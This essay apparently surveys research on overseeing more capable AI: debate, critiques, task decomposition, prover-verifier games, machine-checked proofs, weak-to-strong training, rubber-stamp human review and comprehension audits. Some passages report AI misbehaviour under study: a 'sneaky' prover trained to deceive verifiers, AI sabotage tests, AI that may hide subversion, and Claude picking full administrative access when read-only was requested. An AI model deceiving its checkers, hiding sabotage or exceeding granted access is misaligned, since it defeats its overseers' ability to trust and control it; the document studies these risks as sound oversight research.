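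This is a large improvement, but the judge contributes little to it. When the advisers agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mainly on how good the advisers are. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge has no opposing case to consider. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason reliably and follow instructions, and acknowledge that the method is vulnerable if an adviser is dishonest. The method seems more useful for getting answers from experts an overseer already trusts than for finding out whether to trust them.

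### Why the results differ

The table leaves out the Arcadia experiment, which did not measure how often the judge was right.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Judge | Task | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | The full story | People | Reading | No significant gain |
| Michael, 2023 | The story | People | Reading | Better than consultancy with skilled human debaters |
| Khan, 2024 | The story | People, weaker models | Reading | Better than consultancy |
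| Kenton, 2024 | Ability | Weaker models | Math, code, logic, images | Mixed |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge | People with strong beliefs | COVID-19 claims | 63% to 70% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability | Weaker models | Code, puzzles | 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs of five |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge | People | Science and technology claims | 41% to 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Some knowledge and ability | Weaker models | The same claims | From small gains to large losses |
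| Jiang and colleagues | Ability | Weaker models | Expert-level questions | 49%, against 62% with cooperation |
| Kenton and colleagues | Ability | Weaker model | Training on math | 45% of the gap recovered |
| Wells, 2026 | Ability | Weaker model | Training on math | Better solutions, misled judge |

Debate works most consistently when the judge lacks a fact that a debater can supply. Carro and colleagues suggest this is one reason their human judges benefited from debate and their AI judges mostly didn't. For example, a person who has never heard of exascale computers can learn from a debate that they exist. Repeating that fact doesn't help a model that already has it, and the debater arguing for the wrong answer may persuade the model to abandon the right one.

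When the judge lacks ability, more depends on how the judge treats the arguments. Elasky's conditions explain much of the pattern. The critic must notice errors that the judge would miss, and the judge must be able and willing to verify them. Gemma-3-4B, which fell to 48 percent, may have failed because it couldn't verify the errors. But the conditions come from only five pairs of models, and the two pairs that failed met neither condition, so nobody knows whether a good critic could help a judge that doesn't check.

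The apparent benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. Consultancy often makes judges worse than they would be alone, so debate can beat consultancy while improving little or not at all on the judge alone. Someone considering debate for a real task should therefore test how well the judge does it alone, with a single adviser, and with a debate. An answer key for even a few hundred cases would show whether the debate helps and how often the critic beats the judge.

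### How large the gaps were

The gap in ability was small in most of these experiments. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used could solve 67 percent of the math problems itself, while the model it supervised solved at most 77 percent. The widest gap that Elasky and colleagues tested was between Gemini 3.1 Pro and a judge that could solve few of the puzzles itself. Debate helped there, but the judge could test a proposed rule against the worked examples that come with each puzzle, so solutions were much easier to check than to find.

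The systems knew far more about the subject than the human judges did, but the questions were within human understanding. Anyone could have settled most of the claims about supersonic aircraft or COVID-19 with an hour of searching online. None of these experiments asked people to judge an argument whose decisive step they could not have understood even if someone had explained it patiently. People may face such arguments when they judge a long AI-written proof or a plan for a new kind of medical treatment.

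The opponents were also fairly mild. Some debaters lied because the experimenters assigned them the wrong answer, and others were free to be honest. Kenton and colleagues ran what they call a relatively mild test, in which they instructed a solver to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's verdicts led it to abandon the instruction, probably because solving the problems was the easier way to win. A system that had learned in training to pursue its own aim might not give it up so readily.

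The judge and the debaters usually came from the same family of models, which probably made it easier for the judge to follow the arguments and harder for it to notice errors they shared. Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and a superhuman system may cause different kinds of failure. They add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the small gap in their experiments realistic for the AI judge. People would still have to decide whether to trust that judge.

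A wider gap in ability would probably make Elasky's first condition easier to meet and the second harder. A more capable critic will find more errors that a person would miss, but the errors that remain will tend to be the hardest to verify. The gpt-oss judge responded to a critic by summarizing the arguments, and a person who can't test either side's claims may have little choice but to do the same. Debate's value to such a person depends on whether the critic can reduce its objection to something she can check for herself.

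## Giving the overseer something easier to check

An AI can give an overseer something to check without arguing against another AI. Rebuttals changed few verdicts in the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, so a single critique would have done nearly as well with less computation. Developers can also split up the work, rewrite it or attach a proof that a program can check. The overseer still has to judge something with each of these methods.

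### Critiques

Finding a bug in a program can take hours, while confirming a bug that someone else has pointed out may take a minute. Critiques use this difference by having a model list specific flaws in a piece of work and a person decide whether they are real.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. One typical critique was that a summary placed a story about a quiet king in a medieval kingdom when the story was set in a video game. A reader can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story. People with the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them, and were also about 50 percent more likely to find flaws in summaries that someone had written to mislead them.

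Saunders and colleagues also measured how well models could detect that an answer was flawed and how well they could name the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to name flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore contain information about a flaw that never reaches the overseer.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced programmers who typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, so reducing the false claims meant missing some real bugs. Programmers who edited the model's critiques,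 often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Critics have improved since then. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from AI models, which could also inspect the papers' code and data.

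| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a higher share of wrong criticisms than the best human reviewer, but also a higher share worth acting on. Someone relying on it would have to discard about one criticism in seven, and even experts find it hard to tell which. Two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed 14 percent of the time about whether it was correct. The AI reviewers erred mostly because they knew too little about a subfield's methods, lost track of long papers and their supplements, or exaggerated minor problems.

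A critic that finds no errors is much less informative. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even the combined reviews of different models identified only 56.7 percent of the errors planted in AI-written code and analysis. An overseer who treated a review with no findings as approval would have let through many of the rest.

Still, people often don't know where to look without a critique. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible symptoms. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. A good critique helps by naming the check to run, but it can also narrow a person's attention to the problems it mentions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people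 who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have made the four ratings more similar.

### Splitting the work

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI used it to train a model to summarize books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People could judge any step without reading the book.

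In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a model to check facts by splitting a sentence into separate claims, searching the web for each one, picking out quotations and then rating the sentence as accurate or not. The model rated 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3 percent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

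The researchers then tested which parts of the model's work to show people on the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the model's hidden rating was right, and did not lower it when the rating was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and ratings helped more when the model was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong, so the average gain was not significant. The combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy when people saw the quotations and more of them voted on each sentence. An overseer may do better with raw evidence than with a conclusion, at least when she can interpret the evidence herself.

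Even if a person judges every part correctly, they can miss an error in how the parts connect. For example, a model might split the sentence "The drug saved lives by lowering blood pressure" into the claims that the drug saved lives and that it lowered blood pressure. Both claims could be true even if the drug saved lives in some other way, so checking them would not verify the original sentence.

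Checking each part of a project separately can miss conflicts between parts. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software reported the thrusters' effect in American units and another expected metric ones. Each could have passed a review that looked at it alone. A project with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and some faults involve three or more parts. Summarizing a book in stages has a similar problem. A detail that looks trivial in chapter 3 may explain the ending, but the first round of summaries will have dropped it.

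The overseer therefore also has to judge whether the parts cover the whole task and fit together. If the AI divided the task, she is relying on it for something she can't check by examining each part separately. Critics don't reliably check this for her. McAleese and colleagues tested critics on short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines, which they say may be hard to locate or explain.

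### Solutions written for a weaker reader

A correct solution may be nearly useless to an overseer who can't follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get school math problems right made its solutions harder for people to check in limited time. They then trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could judge.

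The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role, it earns the most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns the most for a wrong solution that convinces the verifier. The verifier then trains on a mixture of both kinds and learns to tell them apart, and the cycle starts again. Good play by both sides has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
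- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it.

Real models only approximate these. But over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, which was surprising because no person had taken part in the training. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws had become subtler. The training produced a solver whose solutions are easier to read, but also a better deceiver, which is useful mainly for testing overseers.

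The readable model solved more problems than the one the researchers started with, but fewer than a model they trained only to be correct. They call this shortfall in accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work, so it is uncertain how much the translations help people.

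A person given a readable solution still has to judge every step. She learns whether the written argument works, but the model may have found the answer another way. That hardly matters in mathematics, but it matters more if she wants to know why an AI recommended one patient for surgery and not another. Kirchner and colleagues also needed the right answers to train their models, and they used problems that a schoolchild could understand. Some arguments may have no version that is clear enough for a person to follow and short enough that she would be willing to read it.

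### Proofs that a program can check

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example of oversight that works across a large capability gap. A person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check works the same way no matter how capable the author is.

Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labor for most mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

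OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 show what this kind of checking can do and how much it leaves to people. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a complete formal proof would have exposed the error before publication.

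But the Lean code that comes with a paper may prove something other than the paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with code, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper addresses Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result in the paper. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could wrongly assume that the main theorem had been checked.

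Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, as volunteers did for the Riemann proof. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that is easy to get wrong: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean, zero is a natural number, so this is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and only an attempt to prove it would fail. Requiring too little is more dangerous than requiring too much, because the weaker statement can have a valid proof. Suppose a company wants proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since nobody required it to keep the items.

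The definitions behind a statement also need reading, and there can be many. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

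Finally, someone has to run the check, which takes effort and expertise, though far less than following 13 million lines of proof. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores, and the author made no claims about the proof until the code had compiled on it. Lean can also have bugs, and in 2026 its developers had to deal with one that affected the core of the checker, so it is worth running independent checking programs too.

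### Training on a weaker teacher's answers

Weak-to-strong training requires less of the overseer than the other methods do. She will make mistakes, but the aim is to produce a model that is more accurate than the answers it learned from.

Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with AI models as both teacher and student. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. After they adjusted the training to encourage GPT-4 to stay confident when it disagreed with its teacher, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on a range of language tasks. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do most of these tasks, and even flawed answers showed it which one to do. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of judgment developers most often need from people. There it usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between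 the teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

Later methods have closed more of the gap in some experiments, and researchers have also given the weak model an easier job. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model criticize the strong model's answers, which the strong model then revises. On two years of problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the weak model solved 40 percent alone and the strong one 71.7 percent. With the weak model's critiques, the strong one solved 75 percent. Those two years contain only 60 problems, so the improvement is two more problems solved. Even so, the critic helped a model that solves many more problems than the critic does alone.

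Besides supplying answers or comments, the human has to decide whether the student learned the task or learned to predict her. A model that gives the truth and a model that gives whatever she would say differ only where she is wrong, and there she would prefer the one that repeats her mistakes. Researchers can tell the two apart because they have an answer key.

### Teaching the overseer

Teaching people what the AI has learned may also narrow the gap. The best-known example comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

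In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity that human players might not know. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying the moves AlphaZero would have played, all four did better on new positions built around the same ideas.

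The experiment had only four players, so some of their improvement may have come from practice or chance. The researchers had also discarded ideas that their student program could not learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ideas that are hardest to teach. The grandmasters were also already among the best players in the world. A hospital could not expect an ordinary doctor to learn an AI's new ideas about kidney disease from a few examples.

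Still, teaching has an advantage over the other methods, because the overseer can still use what she has learned when the AI is absent or wrong. Practice alone had a similar effect on the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7 percent of the time without help, up from 75.1 percent. The model's quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and its ratings and reasoning lowered it.

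A student also has to judge whether the lesson is true. In chess, she can test it by playing games and seeing who wins. But a doctor who learns a new way to read symptoms from an AI could become more confident without becoming more accurate, and might not find out for years.

### Which tasks these methods fit

These methods work best where a person can state exactly what she wants, or where a specific piece of evidence can settle whether she got it.

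| Task | What the AI can provide | What the person still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | A proof that a program checks | The statement and definitions |
| Program with exact requirements | A proof or a set of tests | Whether the requirements cover everything she wants |
| Factual report | Separate claims with quotations | Whether the sources support them, and what the report omits |
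| Scientific paper | Specific criticisms | Whether they are correct and important, and what they missed |
| Large software system | Critiques and tests of each part | How the parts behave together |
| Medical treatment | Predictions tested on earlier patients | Whether this patient resembles them, and which risks are acceptable |
| Political or business strategy | Checked facts and arithmetic | Most of what makes the strategy good or bad |

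The last row is the hardest, partly because it involves values. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values, and that they will have to keep giving their views because values change. This gives people a role however capable AI becomes, but it doesn't give them a set of correct answers to check the AI against. People disagree, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. An AI might predict what a group of people would conclude after a year of careful thought, but to check the prediction, someone would have to find those people and have them spend a year thinking.

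Strategy is hard to split up because whether one move is wise depends on the others and on how rivals respond. A critic can show that a plan relies on a wrong sales figure much more easily than they can show that a plan with correct figures is too bold.

Long-term effects are harder to check because the evidence arrives after the decision. An overseer can ask an AI for forecasts about the next year and check them, but a policy can go as forecast for ten years and fail in the twentieth. A record of good short-term forecasts is some evidence that the AI understands the subject, but that evidence gets weaker the further into the future its advice extends.

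Suppose an AI recommends that a government raise the pension age. Officials can check how many people are approaching retirement, and voters can say how much they think today's workers owe to the next generation. But the recommendation may depend mainly on how fast the economy will grow over the next 40 years, which nobody can check now. Even if the AI cited every source correctly and answered every criticism, officials would still have to decide how far to trust its forecast.

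## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

Methods that make AI work easier to check help only if someone checks it. In organizations, reviewers often stop checking because they have more items than they have time to review, and nearly every item turns out to be fine. They begin to approve items out of habit. This can happen even when the AI is not much more capable than its reviewers, because people also fail to review work they would understand if they read it.

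### Approval by habit

Some of the best current figures on human review come from coding agents, because they ask for permission so often. An agent may prompt the user for approval before it deletes a file or runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these prompts. That could be reasonable, since most commands are routine. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does, but people also seem to pay more attention to a plan for building a feature than to one more command in a long series.

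Anthropic also tested this directly through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, and the other 86 percent approved it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a model allows or blocks each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

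Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automatic check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The 89 percent also has to be weighed against how often the check interrupts harmless work, since a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, it blocks something in about 10 percent of sessions. Still, a company that used prompts alone would depend on human reviewers, and those in this test approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

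Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half have written a standing rule for shell commands, and almost all of those rules in effect allow any command. More careful rules may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in a controlled comparison, rules users wrote in advance let through more actions outside the assigned task than either approval of each action or automatic review did.

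Another remedy is to ask less often. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People should then have more attention for each request, but something has to decide which actions are high-impact. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch, but a busy person might have mistaken it for a routine access request. The Singapore Consensus also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

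An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he goes back to reviewing actions one at a time when the work involves other teams. Even careful approval may mean little if he misreads the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that nobody had previously studied how developers understand individual requests from coding agents.

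### More work than people can read

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read all the code, whether or not it is useful. If each line takes as long to review as before, an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours a day.

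Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed code changes before the company accepts them. In a test on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But engineers had written that code, and Claude may be worse at catching its own mistakes.

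OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. No one can follow three agents all day and also do a job. People do still steer the agents, and over six months they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, intervening doesn't prove understanding, because a researcher can send work back just because a test failed. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

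Bodkin and colleagues also measured human review in about 2,100 public code repositories from organizations that work on AI. By mid-2026, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Where the researchers detected no AI use, another person still formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 54 percent on these changes, and by 64 percent on changes with detected AI use.

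If reviewers wrote as many comments as before about 2.8 times as much code, the comment rate would fall by 65 percent. They may therefore be putting the same effort into reviewing more code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code is cleaner or that automatic tools now catch what people used to mention. Either way, an organization that recorded only whether someone had reviewed each change would have noticed almost nothing.

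### Misplaced trust and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without looking for evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed the system's faulty prompts or overlooked problems it had missed. They made errors about 55 percent of the time when they could have checked the necessary information. The fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiment had a similar problem when the model's ratings were wrong.

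Greater accuracy can make this bias harder to resist. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with an AI tool. If the tool is wrong about one scan in ten, she finds several mistakes every day and learns to look for them. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, she goes 20 working days on average between mistakes but has to look just as hard on each of those days, which few people can do. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people checked more and showed less automation bias when they felt accountable for their decisions, but accountability doesn't give reviewers more time to check.

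Overseers can also lose the skills they need. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's abilities fade when they stop using them. Most people learn a job through routine cases. If a machine takes over those cases and leaves only the unusual ones to the overseer, the overseer has to make the hardest decisions with little practice.

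In 2026, Shen and Tamkin tested a related effect in randomized experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Bodkin and colleagues, using AI weakened the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not make them significantly faster on average. Code reviewers need these skills, and the experiments raise the possibility that many future reviewers will never acquire them. The experiments don't show that experienced engineers forget what they know, because the developers were learning something new.

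The World Economic Forum article proposes regular practice without AI, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts could write one herself every month, which might help her notice a missing clause. Her employer would have to accept slower work on those contracts. Practice can only preserve abilities that people once had, so it doesn't help an overseer whose AI works in ways no person could.

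### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people actually achieve:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Chan and colleagues distinguish both of these from oversight capacity, which is what people could achieve with their expertise, time and tools. Suppose a team's AI-written work needs 400 hours of expert review a month. The team has enough reviewers for 250 hours, but because of deadlines they spend only 100. The gap between needed and actual review is 300 hours, and hiring more reviewers won't narrow it if they face the same deadlines. Hours are a simplification, since a reviewer can spend many of them on work she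 doesn't understand.

Automation can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to review, by leaving detailed logs, and by allowing constant monitoring that human employees wouldn't tolerate. It can widen the gap by producing more work, by making that work harder to understand, and by reducing the number of people who know the systems well. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will win. They propose 14 measurements to find out, and these five bear most directly on oversight:

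| Measurement | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | How often the organization catches it | Not whether an AI would try this on its own |
| Defects in AI work, grouped by type of review | Whether review prevents errors | Some defects never come to light |
| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent reviewing AI work | Not how closely they paid attention |
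| Surveys about high-stakes decisions | How far people relied on AI and who checked it | Staff may understate the AI's part |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | An AI may hide its attempts |

Chan and colleagues consider the surveys, the time records and a list of what AI systems may do without approval among the easiest to start with. They expect the record of defects to take the most effort, but it comes closest to showing whether review works. The record can mislead if reviewers spend most of their time on the riskiest changes, because the most carefully reviewed work might then contain the most defects. A company could avoid this by choosing some changes at random for closer review.

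None of these measurements tells a company when to stop. Bodkin and colleagues propose a test that does.

### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for leading AI laboratories, but none has tried it yet. The auditors would preferably come from outside the laboratory, have as much technical expertise as its staff, and work there for months.

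The auditors first choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it. The auditors select some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as little human review, and others at random. If the responsible people would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only one in 20, the chance is 58 percent, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99 percent.

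The auditors then study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to hold the examination themselves. The team gets short notice, so it can't make up for months of inattention by cramming.

The examination resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain what they built, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze anything or produce answers. They don't all need to know everything, but at least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors check whether the team understood the work when it approved it, and they ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers.

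The required depth depends on the topic:

| Depth | Topics | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good knowledge and signs of careful thought |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behavior | No more than the industry in general understands |

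The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap causes a failure. The laboratory must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team understands it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because that would give them a reason to hide what they don't know. They can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

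A team can pass an audit and still be wrong, because the auditors don't treat errors of scientific judgment as failures of understanding. Passing shows only that someone was in a position to notice problems.

### Cost, and work that no one can explain

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of getting the auditors started. Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 hours for auditors and 7 for staff, which a large laboratory could easily spare. Finding auditors who are expert enough and don't depend on the laboratory's goodwill would be harder. The largest burden would probably be release delays after failed audits, which the estimate leaves out because the trial would not restrict releases. A laboratory under pressure from competitors would have a reason to weaken the standard,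 so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer the law to require audits of every laboratory.

It is less clear what to do when no human can pass. A pause works if the team was rushed or careless, because its members can go back and study what they approved. But suppose an AI devises a better way to train models, and the best researchers still can't explain it after six months. The laboratory could ask the AI for a simpler version and accept worse results, or give up the method. It could also ask the auditors to move the method into the "limited" category, where the team would no longer have to explain it.

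Bodkin and colleagues already make an exception of this kind for the inner workings of AI models. Without it, every team would fail, since nobody fully understands why trained models behave as they do. But the exception ties the standard to what the industry understands. If auditors extended it to each new thing nobody could explain, teams would keep passing while understanding less and less of their work.

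Bodkin and colleagues want to require human understanding until someone makes a strong case that development is safe without it. This is the more honest approach, because if a laboratory relaxes its audits whenever reviewers stop understanding the work, the audits can't reveal that loss of understanding. But it also puts the laboratory at a disadvantage, since it would have to leave a better method unused when its reviewers don't understand it, while a rival without audits adopts that method.

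### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include some in courts and school admissions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that developers must enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 14 also addresses automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

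Gardhouse and colleagues find that developers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organizations that use the system, but those organizations have no clear duty to implement the specified measures. Legislators have also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some types and August 2, 2028 for others.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, such as automatically refusing a loan. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators have said that companies can't avoid this rule with a token human review. Human involvement must be meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the power to change the decision and know enough to assess all the relevant information.

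Neither law deals clearly with an overseer who is present and trained but less capable than the AI. Suppose a caseworker reviews an AI's recommendations on disability benefits. She has plenty of time and full authority to overrule the AI, but she can't follow the patterns it relies on from thousands of past cases, and she is usually wrong when she overrules it.

Her employer seems to satisfy Article 26, since she is as competent and well trained as a caseworker can be. Whether the system satisfies Article 14 depends on what it means to interpret the output correctly. A developer can easily comply if she only needs to know that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the applicant qualifies. But if she must be able to judge whether the score is right for this applicant, perhaps no design could comply, and nobody could lawfully sell the system for this use. Article 14 requires only what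 is "appropriate and proportionate," which leaves room for the less demanding reading. Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 relies on people being able to follow a system's actions in real time and halt or reverse them, which is often unrealistic for AI agents.

Article 22 of the GDPR is more relevant to the caseworker's problem because it concerns what the reviewer knows. If she can't weigh the relevant data, the law may treat the decision as fully automated despite her review. But Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in some cases, including when the person affected explicitly consents, so the agency might ask applicants to agree to a process that its own caseworker can't judge. Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to most AI-written code or research. Neither article requires an organization to test how many errors its reviewers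 catch.

### Signs that review has become empty

An organization doesn't have to wait for an audit or a lawsuit to notice that its reviewers have stopped reviewing. Several signs are fairly easy to check:

- Reviewers approve work faster than they could have read it.
- They miss most of the errors that someone plants to test them, or nobody has ever planted any.
- They reject much less at the end of a long session than at the beginning.
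- The amount of AI-written work has multiplied, but the hours for review have not.
- A reviewer has to write a justification to overrule the AI but can approve its work with one click.
- Nobody on the team can explain the approved work without asking the AI.
- Customers or breakdowns reveal most of the serious defects, long after a reviewer has signed off.

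## Deciding how much authority to hand over

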